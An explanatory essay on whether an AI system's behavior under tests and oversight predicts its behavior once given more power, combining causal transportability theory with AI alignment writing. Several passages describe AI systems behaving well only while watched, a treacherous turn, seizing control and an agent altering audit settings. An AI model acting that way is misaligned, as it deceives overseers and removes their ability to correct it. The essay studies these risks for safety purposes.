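# Will an AI system behave the same once it holds real power? Formal criteria for carrying behavior from tests to high stakes

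## The question, and the concepts needed to ask it

Developers learn how an AI system behaves mainly by watching it under controlled conditions, where it has few resources and permissions and people check the results. They then use what they saw to decide how much more to entrust to it. Suppose a company's AI agent places orders with suppliers. The agent can spend up to €500 at a time, an accountant reviews every order, and in 10,000 orders the agent has never misused the money. The company now proposes to give it a yearly budget of €50 million and stop the reviews. Does the agent's record justify that?

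People observe a system's behavior in a *source setting*, where it has little power, and use that record to predict its behavior in a *target setting*, where it will have much more. *Power* here means the options, resources and freedom from correction that let a system bring about large effects. The system's *disposition* links the two settings. It is the rule, possibly probabilistic, by which the system chooses actions across situations, including ones it has never met. Having a disposition in this sense does not require feelings or an inner life.

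Write d(a | x) for the probability that the agent takes action a in situation x, where x covers everything the agent has to go on, such as its instructions, the size of the budget and the presence of a reviewer. The company wants to know how often each action will occur in the target setting:

Pₜ(a) = Σₓ d(a | x) · Pₜ(x)

The formula averages the agent's behavior across situations, weighting each situation by how often it will come up. The 10,000 orders give a good estimate of d for small, reviewed orders, but the new arrangement consists of large, unreviewed ones. "Never misuse money" and "never misuse money while someone is checking" are different dispositions, and both fit all 10,000 orders.

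More orders of the same sort would not help. If the orders are independent, zero misuses in 10,000 puts the misuse rate below about 3 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, but only for further small, reviewed orders. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an article on a website that collected early writing on AI alignment, compares the situation to drawing balls from a barrel. Random draws from one barrel support a statistical guarantee only about later draws from that barrel. They can still be evidence about another barrel if there is reason to think the two are alike.

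*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three things that any inference from a safety test to real use requires: a large enough sample, test inputs that represent the inputs in use, and reason to think that a pass reflects a lasting property of the system rather than skill at passing tests. The company has a large enough sample, but its test inputs cannot be representative because the purpose of the proposal is to change the inputs the system receives.

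A few test drives can show that a car is safe because it will behave in much the same way on other roads, as *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out. We can't assume this of a system with complex behavior, and a few severe failures can reverse an otherwise favorable judgment of its safety. Behavior can differ between tests and real use even when the system's power stays the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed expert review, describes this difference as an "evaluation gap". In one of its examples, medical models with strong benchmark scores gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a study of more than 300,000 real interactions.

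### What changes when a system gains power

"More power" can mean several different changes. The agent may get new actions. With €500 it could not sign a ten-year contract, so the record contains no case of it refusing a corrupt one. Familiar actions may have new consequences, as when an order based on a bad forecast wastes millions instead of a few hundred euros. Oversight may weaken or disappear. The company may also retrain the agent or replace its model with a more capable one.

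New actions, consequences and oversight change the situations x that the agent faces but leave the rule d as it was. Retraining changes d, so the old record then describes a different system. Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) makes a similar distinction between a system's *affordances*, the resources and opportunities its environment offers for affecting the world, and its *absolute capabilities and propensities*, everything it could do and what it tends to do. Apollo recommends an audit whenever someone proposes to change a system's affordances, so under its scheme the larger budget would call for an audit even though the model is unchanged.

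In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a human example to contrast new options with new capabilities. Giving a person who seems extremely nice the chance to kill you and take your money is different from first giving them a new intelligence-enhancing drug and then giving them that chance. He expects gains in capability to alter a system's psychology more deeply and less predictably than new options do. He advises raising capabilities only while the system has no dangerous options, testing the new version thoroughly, and then opening up the options.

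Removing oversight deserves particular attention because the reviews could be the reason for the clean record. Carlsmith (2025), in a talk at the University of Texas at Austin, described an office worker who has access to the company's accounts and could embezzle. Employers rely on security measures, the law and social pressure as well as the worker's virtue. Under those conditions, an honest worker and a dishonest but prudent one would both have a clean record.

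### Interventions, identifiability and overlap

Causal theory has precise terms for what is missing here. A *structural causal model* is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes and of unobserved factors. For the purchasing agent, one equation might be action = f(type of order, size of order, review, u), where u stands for the unobserved factors. An *intervention*, written do(x) in Judea Pearl's notation, replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. So do(review = none) means abolishing review for orders of every type.

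That is not the same as looking at orders that happened to go unreviewed. Change the example a little. Nine orders in ten are for office supplies, and the company already lets those through without review. The tenth is for cloud computing, where the agent could easily add some computing time for purposes of its own, and the accountant checks every one. Suppliers' records later show no misuse among the unreviewed orders, so the observed misuse rate without review is zero. Now suppose that the agent would pad one cloud order in five if nobody were checking. Under do(review = none) the overall rate would be

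0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

or 2 percent. The observed zero was a fact about office supplies.

A quantity is *identifiable* if the data, together with the stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. The 2 percent is not identifiable from the company's records because they contain no unreviewed cloud orders. The 0.2 could therefore be any number from 0 to 1, and the overall rate could be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent. The records lack *overlap*, the condition that every kind of situation met in the target setting also occurred in the source setting. The company could restore overlap by skipping the review of a few randomly chosen cloud orders and checking the suppliers' records later. Each skipped review would put at most €500 at risk. The sum above would then give the right answer if type of order is the only thing that influences both review and misuse.

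### Generalization without room for mistakes

Applying the same remedy to the €50 million budget would mean handing over the money and seeing what happens. For AI systems able to do irreversible harm, Carlsmith calls this difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". He defines *dangerous inputs* as situations in which a system has a real chance of succeeding at "rogue" behavior, at worst a permanent seizure of control from people. An input here is the system's entire situation, including its history and what it can affect. Developers can train and test on safe inputs, but they cannot directly check what the system does on dangerous ones without running the risk they want to rule out. If the system does seize control, they cannot fix the design and try again. If it doesn't, they still have to succeed again with each later system that has such options.

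Whether an input is safe or dangerous doesn't depend only on whether the system has been deployed. A training environment with a security hole may be dangerous because it could let a system copy itself out, while a deployed system under strong enough oversight may face only safe inputs.

Carlsmith thinks the leap might not be so hard taken alone. Five further problems make it worse:

- **Evaluation.** People may be unable to judge the behavior they see, even on safe inputs. If the accountant cannot tell a fair price from an inflated one, the clean record is partly an artifact.
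- **Control in testing.** Recognizing bad behavior is not the same as being able to stop it. Developers could see current models give in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around their training) and still could not reliably prevent it.
- **Access to data.** Some harmless situations are out of reach, such as a world in which someone has cured cancer, and others take months to run. Safe situations also grow scarcer as systems improve. A very persuasive system may be dangerous merely to talk to.
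- **Adversarial behavior.** A system may behave well in tests in order to gain the chance to behave otherwise, a possibility that engineers of bridges and reactors never have to consider.
- **Opacity.** Developers understand little of how a trained model arrives at its outputs, so they cannot easily read the rule off the machinery.

In causal terms, problems with evaluation distort the measurement of the action, and limited access leaves more gaps in the overlap between source and target. Adversarial behavior is a worse problem because the agent then chooses its action based partly on the difference between source and target.

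### The older argument from a change of context

Arbital described much of this earlier, as a change of context between a "development" phase and a phase in which the AI acts on the real world. It also explains why good behavior might stop at the boundary. A worry about barrel B needs a specific reason like this, because general doubt about induction applies to every prediction. For example, nobody can prove that electrons will weigh the same next year, but nobody worries that they won't.

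The reason Arbital develops most fully is that the same goal can lead to bad outcomes once the system has more options. Let U be the quantity the system maximizes and V the value of the outcome to people, with V = 0 for never switching the system on. While the system chooses from a narrow set of policies Π₁, the policy with the highest expected U also has a positive expected V. Later, with U unchanged, it chooses from a wider set Π₂, where the policy with the highest expected U has a negative expected V. Arbital's example is a system that maximizes smiles. At first it can get smiles only by doing its job well, but later it can administer heroin. Similarly, a purchasing agent that maximizes *reported* savings would look for cheaper suppliers while it controlled only small orders, and falsify the reports once it controlled the accounts.

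In a variant that Arbital calls the treacherous turn, the programmers expect a good outcome, but the system already expects one they would hate and behaves well until they can no longer interfere. A con man does the same when he hands over five dollars on Tuesday in the hope of stealing ten billion on Wednesday. The remaining class, "revving into the red", covers cases where more computation makes some part of the system operate in unusual ways. For example, the system may begin to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous effects, which then dominate its decisions.

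How worrying this is depends on what kind of rule d is. In the smile example, the system ranks outcomes and takes the best one available, so each new option could become its top choice. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), argues that safety can instead rest on motivations that apply to the action itself. An agent that rejects any action that involves lying does not start lying because it has more options. He grants that this protection is limited, because people will want some systems to pursue long-term results tenaciously, which creates pressure against any prohibition and tends to lead to actions the prohibition fails to cover. In the Texas talk, Carlsmith imagined an AI that never steals, but only because stealing has always meant breaking a lock, which it dislikes. It turns out not to mind electronic locks, but nobody could have distinguished it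 from an honest system by its earlier record.

### Trust without a test

People trust one another in untested situations. Carlsmith is confident that his friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had the chance. Engineers also landed people on the moon on the first attempt.

Both examples include reasons for confidence that don't apply to the purchasing agent. Carlsmith remarks in the talk that Bob would rather not go to prison, so confidence in Bob rests partly on his incentives, and the company plans to remove that kind of incentive. The rest comes from long experience with human beings in general. The moon landing followed many tests on close analogs, and no part of the rocket was trying to mislead the engineers. However, developers can study an AI far more intensively than anyone could study Bob. They can run it through an enormous range of safe situations at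 computer speed and repeat the tests after every change in training.

A stronger consideration, to my mind the strongest if it were stated as a matter of arithmetic, is visible in the formula for Pₜ(a).

The disposition has to be safe only in situations that will actually arise, those where Pₜ(x) is above zero. Carlsmith likewise argues that a system need not behave well on every conceivable dangerous input. Whoever deploys the system can partly control which situations it meets. If the company kept the accountant for orders above €10,000, it would have to trust an untested rule in fewer situations. Carlsmith therefore treats safety as relative to an environment and a level of capability. He also takes some comfort that the good behavior of current models already extends fairly well, though imperfectly, to situations somewhat unlike their training.

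Developers can also test whether an AI's behavior carries over to new situations before they rely on it. Suppose an AI has access to a button that would give it more computing power, which would help with almost any task, and its developers train it never to press the button. They have never tested it with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can leave fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of training and check whether the AI still avoids the button when it first meets each group. If it does, they can expect the same with Dolphins fans. Carlsmith finds that inference easy to accept, provided the AI is not trying to mislead anyone.

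It is easy because nobody can think of a way the choice of football team would affect the pressing of buttons. People can think of several ways power might affect behavior: the reviewer has gone, the prize is larger, and power is said to corrupt, at least in humans. Carlsmith doubts that safe rehearsals would capture everything that matters about the dangerous case, and suspects that some extrapolation beyond what was tested will always be needed. To use the agent's record to predict how it will act with power, the company would have to say which parts of the process that produces its actions stay the same when the budget grows and the accountant leaves. Causal theorists express such claims in selection diagrams, which are causal diagrams with extra nodes marking where two settings may differ.

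## When causal theory licenses carrying a finding to a new setting

Selection diagrams grew out of a complaint about how researchers had discussed generalization for decades. *Internal validity* concerns whether the treatment made a difference in the experiment itself. *External validity* concerns which other people, settings, treatments and measurements the result applies to. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley (1963) considered the question of external validity "never completely answerable" and listed four reasons a result may not generalize. A test given beforehand may change how people respond to the treatment. The people selected may respond unusually. Earlier treatments may still be affecting people when they receive later ones. The experimental arrangements may also affect behavior, so the result may not hold for people who receive the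 treatment in ordinary life. This last problem may apply to the purchasing agent, whose every order an accountant reviews.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, object that this literature consists mainly of "threats" and rarely states "licensing assumptions", the conditions under which a result does carry over. They suggest that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because citing a threat looks prudent and stating an assumption invites attack. They also suggest that threats are easier to state, since they can be described in plain English, while a licensing assumption needs a formal account of what a setting is and how two settings differ. The complaint seems fair, because a researcher who has only a list of threats can explain why a transfer might fail but can't show that one would succeed.

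### Selection diagrams and transportability

A *selection diagram* shows where two settings, a source and a target, might differ even though they have the same causal diagram, meaning the same variables and the same arrows between them. In the source, fᵢ is the equation for variable Vᵢ, and Uᵢ is the set of unobserved factors in that equation. An asterisk marks the target's version of anything, so fᵢ* is the target's equation for Vᵢ. The selection diagram is the shared causal diagram with an added arrow Sᵢ → Vᵢ wherever fᵢ might differ from fᵢ* or the distribution of Uᵢ might differ between the settings. The added variables Sᵢ are called selection nodes.

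A researcher adds a node at Vᵢ if the mechanism producing Vᵢ might differ between the two settings. The researcher makes a claim only by leaving a node off, which asserts that the mechanism is the same in both. Someone who puts a node on every variable treats the settings as sharing no mechanisms, and can therefore learn about the target setting only from data collected there.

Transportability extends the idea of identifiability to data from two settings. Suppose researchers have run experiments in the source but can only observe the target. They want to know P*(y | do(x)), the distribution of outcome y in the target if everyone there received treatment x. This effect is *transportable* if the source observations, the source experiments and the target observations together determine it uniquely in every pair of models that fits the selection diagram.

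A finding can be transportable even if the result differs in the new setting. The economist Charles Manski defined external validity as getting the same distribution of outcomes in the experiment and in the actual program. Pearl and Bareinboim call this direct transportability and treat it as a special case, because it does not allow for correcting the result with what is known about the new setting.

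### Three trials in Los Angeles

Their running example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York. The percentages below are illustrative.

**Age.** New Yorkers are older on average. The diagram has one selection node, pointing to age (z), and none pointing to the outcome, so it contains the assumption that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. The correct formula takes the age-specific results from Los Angeles and weights them by New York's ages:

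P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

Suppose 80 percent of younger and 40 percent of older patients recover under the treatment. In Los Angeles, where 70 percent are younger, the overall rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 68 percent. In New York, where 40 percent are younger, it is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 56 percent. Demographers have reweighted figures like this for over a century, and the diagram shows when doing so is valid.

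**Language skill.** Now suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age. Language skill affects neither treatment nor recovery, but it is correlated with age. In Los Angeles, 20 percent of younger people and 80 percent of older people have strong skills. Overall, 38 percent of people in Los Angeles have strong skills, compared with 56 percent in New York. In the trial, 55 percent of patients with strong skills recover, compared with 76 percent of other patients, only because those with strong skills tend to be older. Reweighting these two rates by New York's skill levels gives a recovery rate of 64 percent. Whether that is correct depends on why the cities differ.

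| Why the results or skill levels look as they do | True recovery rate in New York under treatment |
|---|---|
| New Yorkers have the same ages but acquire the skills younger | 68 percent: copy the Los Angeles result |
| New Yorkers are older, and skill goes with age as in Los Angeles | 56 percent: neither copying nor reweighting by skill works |
| Skill itself, and not age, affects how people respond | 64 percent: reweight by skill |

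All three explanations fit the Los Angeles trial and the 56 percent. Pearl and Bareinboim make the general point that any joint distribution of treatment, outcome and skill that could arise when skill only stands in for age could also arise when skill itself changes the treatment's effect. Yet one case may call for copying the finding and the other for reweighting it. More data on the same three variables will not show which case holds. That requires knowing how the difference came about, or measuring age.

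**A biomarker.** In the last example z lies on the causal path between treatment and outcome. A drug lowers cholesterol, and cholesterol affects heart disease, though the drug also affects heart disease in other ways. Once a trial has shown that cholesterol predicts heart disease, manufacturers rush to sell other products that lower it, and the drug's effect on cholesterol may change. The selection node points to cholesterol. The formula is now

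P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z | x)

The weights are the proportions of people at each cholesterol level among those who take the drug in the target population. If the drug lowered cholesterol in 80 percent of trial patients, and heart disease struck 5 percent of those patients and 15 percent of the rest, the trial's overall rate was 7 percent. If only half of the people who take the drug in the target population have low cholesterol, the expected rate there is 10 percent.

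### The derivation

The cholesterol formula looks like a small variation on the age formula, but it needs its own justification. People who choose to take the drug may be healthier to begin with, so simply counting heart disease among New York's drug-takers would mislead. Pearl's *do-calculus* supplies the justification. It consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x): when to drop an observation, when to replace an action by an observation, and when to drop an action. The diagram determines whether each rule applies. Write s* for "in the target". The laws of probability alone give

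P(y | do(x), s*) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) · P(z | do(x), s*)

The selection node influences heart disease only through cholesterol. Once cholesterol and treatment are fixed, knowing which setting we are in adds nothing about heart disease, and s* drops out of the left-hand factor:

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P(z | do(x), s*)

No hidden factor affects both drug-taking and cholesterol. Giving people the drug therefore has the same effect on cholesterol as the researchers see among people who take it anyway, so do(x) becomes x in the right-hand factor:

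= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P(z | x, s*)

In the formula above, the trial supplies the left-hand factor, which contains do(x) but no s*. Observing the target is enough for the right-hand factor because it contains s* but no do(x). Likewise, under Pearl and Bareinboim's general criterion, an effect is transportable if the rules can confine the selection nodes to terms without a do-operator. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, contrasts this with ordinary causal inference from observational data, which aims to eliminate the do-operator altogether.

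The first rewriting in the derivation would be invalid if a hidden factor, such as diet, affected both cholesterol and heart disease. If a hidden factor affected both drug-taking and cholesterol, the second rewriting would be invalid, and the researchers would need a new experiment in the target to measure the drug's effect on cholesterol there. New Yorkers may also be more willing than Angelenos to take the drug, which puts a selection node on the treatment, but the effect still carries over because the trial assigned treatment at random.

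### What it means when the answer is no

Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, give an algorithm that determines whether a derivation exists, so failing to find one by hand need not leave the question open. The algorithm breaks the effect into factors and tries to obtain each one, either from the source experiments or from observing the target. It returns a correct formula if one exists, and otherwise returns the part of the diagram that prevents transport, called an *s-hedge*. An effect is transportable if and only if the diagram contains no s-hedge for it. They also proved that the do-calculus is complete for this task, meaning that its three rules, with ordinary probability, are enough to derive every transportable effect of this kind.

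The smallest diagram that yields a "no" has a treatment X that affects an outcome Y, a hidden factor U that affects both, and a selection node on Y. Every variable is 0 or 1, and U is a coin flip. Left to themselves, people take the treatment exactly when U = 1. Let S be 0 in the source and 1 in the target, and let ⊕ mean "exactly one of the two is 1". Here are two models of recovery:

- Model 1: Y = (X ⊕ U) ⊕ S
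- Model 2: Y = 1 if S = 1 or X ⊕ U = 1, and otherwise Y = 0

In the source, both models reduce to Y = X ⊕ U, so they make the same predictions for every observation and experiment there. In the target, people still choose X = U, and all of them recover under both models. No amount of the available data could therefore distinguish the two models. But if everyone in the target were given the treatment, half would recover under Model 1 and all would recover under Model 2.

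A "no" therefore means that the data and the stated assumptions are not enough to determine the effect in the target, which may still be the same as in the original setting. A new kind of data, such as results from a small experiment in the target, might settle the question, and so might a stronger assumption. Pearl and Bareinboim allow for the worst case, in which any variable may alter the effect of any other, and point out that a researcher willing to rule out some of these interactions can carry more findings to the target.

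Whether a finding carries over also depends on how many of the outcome's causes the researchers set. If no selection node points to the outcome Y, the effect of setting all of Y's direct causes always carries over. The effect of setting only one of them may not, because a difference further back in the causal chain can prevent it. The next section applies this to a causal diagram of a gain in power.

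The algorithm takes the diagram as given. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that drawing it requires knowing, at least roughly, where the two settings may differ, and that this is more demanding than drawing a causal diagram for one setting. They also set aside measurement error, small samples and doubt about the diagram.

### The same license in medical statistics

Medical statisticians derived the age formula differently. People who join clinical trials often differ from the patients doctors later treat in ways that change how well the treatment works. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) gives sufficient conditions for correcting for these differences. It uses *potential outcomes*, where Yˣ is the outcome a person would have under treatment x, whether or not they receive it.

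Three of their five conditions concern the trial itself. A participant's recorded outcome is their potential outcome under the treatment they got, the treatment groups are comparable, and every participant had some chance of getting each treatment. A well-run randomized trial should meet these. The other two carry the result outward:

- **Exchangeability.** Among people with the same measured characteristics z, participants and non-participants have the same average Yˣ.
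- **Overlap.** Every combination of those characteristics found in the target had some chance of appearing in the trial.

The average outcome in the target is then

E[Yˣ | target] = Σ_z E[Y | x, z, trial] · P(z | target)

which is the New York formula for age, written for averages. The characteristics z have to include the *effect modifiers*, the variables on which the size of the effect depends, wherever trial and target differ in them.

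One way to compute the answer is to let each participant represent similar people outside the trial. If people of a certain kind joined with probability 0.2, each one who joined represents (1 − 0.2)/0.2 = 4 who did not (with a further correction for the chance of being given treatment x). At a probability of 0.01, each represents 99, so a few unusual participants can change the result substantially. At zero, overlap fails because no participant can represent people of that kind.

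That causes trouble when the trial's rules excluded some people in the target population. Dahabreh and colleagues conclude that the result can apply to them only if they were excluded for something irrelevant to the outcome once z is known. A trial that recruited in a few regions may still apply elsewhere if region makes no difference among otherwise similar patients. But if a trial excluded everyone over 75 and age does make a difference, the target population has to exclude them too.

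The two outward conditions, overlap and exchangeability, differ in how well they can be tested. *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (2022) describes overlap as testable in principle, though hard to check when z contains many variables, and exchangeability as often "a strong and untestable assumption", a problem discussed in a later section. Assuming exchangeability does not commit researchers to one causal diagram. *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials* (2019) shows that a single set of such conditions holds across a class of causal graphs. But it is easier to argue about whether a particular arrow exists in a diagram than about whether potential outcomes are independent of participation. Pearl, discussing a different problem, calls the language of independence among counterfactuals "rather opaque".

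When researchers want only the difference between two treatments, a weaker condition is enough. The difference has to match between participants and non-participants with the same z, but the average under each treatment does not. Predicting how often an agent will misuse money requires the stronger condition, because that rate is an average, which the weaker condition does not determine.

Dahabreh and colleagues note that the condition about recorded outcomes rules out *Hawthorne effects*, in which people behave differently because they are taking part in a study. *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials* (2024) deals with trials where taking part does affect the outcome. It replaces Yˣ with the outcome a person would have if they were both put in the trial and given x, and states the exchangeability condition for that outcome. Researchers can then still transport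 a result, but it predicts what the target population would do under trial conditions. Applying it to ordinary life takes another assumption, so Campbell and Stanley's worry about experimental arrangements remains, though it can now be stated precisely.

### Bounding what the data do not fix

When the algorithm returns "no," the data may still rule out most possibilities, just as the purchasing agent's records showed that its misuse rate without review was at most 10 percent. Finding such limits is called *partial identification*. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) extend it to new settings in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*. They look for the highest value that a quantity such as a classifier's error rate could take in the target, across all models that reproduce the source data and are consistent with the selection diagram.

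Infinitely many such models exist, but when the variables have finitely many values, a search can cover a manageable family of them and still find the worst case. Suppose X and Y can each be 0 or 1. However complicated the hidden causes, each case must respond to X in one of four ways: Y is always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. A model can then be described by how often each response occurs together with each value of X. The search varies these proportions to make the target error as large as possible, while requiring them to reproduce the source data and to match between settings wherever there is no selection node. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the resulting bound is tight, meaning that some model consistent with everything known attains it, so guaranteeing a smaller maximum error would require more data or assumptions.

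In one of their simulated examples, one source shares the target's mechanism for Y, and the other shares its mechanism for X. A classifier that errs about 11 percent of the time in one source and 6 percent in the other has a worst-case error of about 18 percent in the target, which is a usable guarantee obtained without any data from the target.

Another of their simulations shows that, without a diagram, low error in the sources can be a poor guide to error in the target. The label depended on ten observed causes and a hidden factor. One classifier used the causes plus a signal that tracked the hidden factor almost perfectly in both sources but might be produced by a different mechanism in the target. It erred 1 percent of the time in one source and 4 percent in the other, but 49 percent in the simulated target and about 90 percent in the worst target compatible with the data and diagram.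 A second classifier used only an effect of the label, which the same mechanism produced in every setting. Its source errors were slightly higher, at 3 and 5 percent, so anyone choosing by track record would have rejected it, yet it erred 4 percent of the time in the simulated target and about 5 percent in the worst case.

The same thing happened with images of handwritten digits, where color had agreed with the correct label 90 percent of the time in one source and 80 percent in the other. Ordinary training produced a classifier with a worst-case error of about 95 percent, because it had learned to rely on color. Training repeatedly against the worst target found so far reduced this to about 25 percent, the best achievable. Jalaldoust and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, since only their method received the selection diagram. Their method worked because the diagram indicated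 that color might behave differently.

### Choosing actions in a new environment

Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, use these bounds to help a learner choose actions. In a *bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions, sees the reward, and tries to minimize its *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with always picking the best action. Here the learner also has data from other environments and a selection diagram showing where they may differ from its own. It can't simply copy whatever worked elsewhere, because the drug that does the most good in Houston may be the wrong choice in Boston if unobserved habits such as diet differ between the cities.

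In their simplest experiment, two variables A and B affect the reward, which is 0 or 1. The source experiment set only B and left A to follow its natural course, and A's mechanism may differ in the target. The learner wants to know the average reward in the target if it sets A = 0 and B = 1. When the source experimenters set B = 1, A happened to be 0 in 50.25 percent of cases, and in 29.65 percent of all these cases A was 0 and the reward was 1. Nobody knows what reward forcing A to 0 would have produced in the remaining 49.75 percent. The average reward would be 0.2965 if the reward had been 0 in all of those, and 0.2965 + 0.4975 = 0.794 if it had been 1 in all of them.

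The same reasoning gives a range for each combination of settings:

| Action | Lowest possible average reward | Highest possible average reward |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | 0.1675 | 1 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 0.2965 | 0.7940 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 0.8325 | 1 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 0.2935 | 0.7960 |

Setting A = 1 and B = 0 yields at least 0.8325. Both actions with B = 1 have upper bounds below that, so the learner can discard them before trying any action. It then experiments with the remaining two, keeping its running estimate for each within the transported range. Over 50,000 rounds, its average regret was 47.94, compared with 130.16 for a similar learner without the source data. Even in a test where the bounds eliminated no action, they cut regret to 38.6 percent of the comparison learner's because they still limited the estimates.

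Most of that learning still happens by trial and error in the target setting. This is acceptable if a bad choice loses a little reward, but not if a single bad choice could be irreversible, which is the case Carlsmith worries about. Only the elimination step happens before the learner acts, and it is no more reliable than the selection diagram it is based on.

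## A gain in power written as a causal diagram

No published theorem states when an AI system's behavior with little power predicts its behavior with much more. The diagram and calculations below apply published definitions, mainly those of Pearl and Bareinboim, to this question. The numbers are illustrative.

The closest published result covers a smaller change. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares *payoff-equivalent* environments, which look different but give the same payoffs for the same choices. Suppose the purchasing agent sees the same two bids once in a table and once in a chain of emails. The evaluator knows that the agent's choice should depend on price and quality, but not whether it does. If it depends on them alone, the agent's error rate will be the same with tables and emails. A difference between the two rates would show that the layout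 also matters. A gain in power falls outside this result because it changes the payoffs, since a padded €5 million order is worth more than a padded €500 order.

### The diagram

Seven variables are enough for a first version.

| Variable | For the purchasing agent | What puts a selection node on it |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The orders and contracts it can place | It gains new actions |
| Expected consequences | What it predicts each order would lead to | Familiar actions have larger effects |
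| Perceived oversight | Its estimate of the chance that someone would catch and reverse a violation | Reviews stop |
| Goal | What its choices tend to bring about | Further training |
| Ability | Its skill at predicting and planning | Further training, or a more capable model |
| Decision | The order it places | Further training, or a more capable model |
| Outcome | What happens to the money | Actions have larger effects, or reviews stop |

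The first five variables have arrows into the decision, and the decision has an arrow into the outcome. Ability also affects expected consequences and perceived oversight, since a more able agent may notice a gap in the reviews that a less able one would miss. The outcome needs its own selection nodes because the same decision can now end differently. For example, a padded invoice that the accountant would have caught before the agent gained power now goes through.

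Expected consequences and perceived oversight get selection nodes even if the agent still forms its estimates the same way, because the facts it works from have changed.

Some of this follows Apollo Research, whose causal chain runs from a system's affordances, capabilities and propensities to its behavior. Apollo also distinguishes what a system can do with its present affordances from what it could do with others it can obtain. A model that can't add six-digit numbers may be able to find a calculator online. Similarly, an agent with €50 million could buy software or hire people. If it acts over months, the diagram needs an arrow from each decision to the options the agent has later. The agent might also gain access to the audit software's settings, which would add an arrow from its decisions to later oversight. Pearl and Bareinboim allow new arrows like these if the modeler starts from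 the target's diagram and the arrows never form a loop.

The company's proposal changes options, consequences and oversight at once. Heckman (2008), in *Econometric Causality*, complains that researchers often measure the effect of a whole package of interventions and rarely separate the effects of its parts. If the agent starts to misuse money after the change, the company won't know whether the budget or the missing accountant was responsible. It would learn more by making the changes one at a time.

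### The same weights with more resources

Suppose the company raises the budget without changing the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. It also keeps the agent's standing instructions and the databases the agent consults. Apollo counts both as parts of an AI system because they can change what the system is able to do. Any instructions that do change, such as a notice of the new budget, count as part of the situation x.

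The same program then runs in both settings. Goal, ability and decision get no selection nodes, and the company can confirm this by checking that the files are identical. Because no selection node points to the decision, the d that produced the records also applies in the target setting, and averaging it over the target's mix of situations gives the target rate Pₜ(a). Machine-learning researchers call this *covariate shift*, where the mix of inputs changes but the rule from input to output stays fixed.

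That average still requires a value of d for every situation in the target, and the records contain no large, unreviewed orders. Jalaldoust and colleagues assume there are no such gaps. The theory therefore permits the transfer, but the company can't calculate the average without a value of d for those orders.

An agent's behavior can also change greatly while its rule stays the same. If it reads that nobody will review its orders, it can act differently without any change in its weights. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) points out that no finite record of evaluated behavior can exclude this possibility.

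*Overlap Violations in External Validity* (Huang, 2024) analyzes the same problem in a trial of cash grants in northern Uganda. The grants raised participants' earnings by about 14,000 shillings. Reweighting the participants to resemble people across the region in age, gender, education and possessions lowered the estimate to about 7,200. But everyone in the trial had applied and passed a screening, so the trial has no results for people who lacked the motivation to apply, and measuring motivation more precisely wouldn't supply them. The purchasing agent's records have the same kind of gap, because review never varied in them.

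Huang shows that the error from leaving out a group is the group's share of the target population multiplied by the difference between its average effect and everyone else's. For the grants in Uganda, the estimated gain in earnings could disappear if just 18 percent of the region's people had no counterpart in the trial and whether people had a counterpart explained 18 percent of the variation in the grants' effect.

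### A worked example

Suppose a different purchasing agent occasionally breaks its spending rules. For now, assume that its violation rate depends only on how likely it thinks it is to get away with a violation, and that someone can sort the orders by this perceived chance.

| Perceived chance of getting away with it | Violation rate | Share of source orders | Share of target orders |
|---|---|---|---|
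| Low | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| Medium | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| High | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.7 |

The overall rate in the source is

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0023

and in the target it is

0.1 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.0371

The rate rises sixteenfold, from 0.23 to 3.71 percent, though the agent has not changed. Someone who knew the rate at each level could have predicted this increase, but the overall source rate alone would have given a badly wrong estimate.

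The prediction relies heavily on the few source orders at the high level. Of 10,000 source orders, 100 would be at that level, with about five violations among them. Five in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 1.6 to 11 percent, which puts the target rate between about 1.4 and 8.1 percent. The company could narrow that range by testing more orders at the high level.

Now suppose the new budget also creates opportunities at a fourth level, "decisive", where the agent is almost certain that nobody could detect or undo a violation. The target shares are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for the familiar levels and 0.3 for the decisive one, which never occurred in the source. If r is the unknown violation rate at that level, the overall rate is

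0.1 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3r = 0.0221 + 0.3r

Since r could be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate lies in [0.0221, 0.3221]. This range is 0.3 wide because 30% of target orders are at the unseen level, and more source orders of the familiar kinds would not narrow it.

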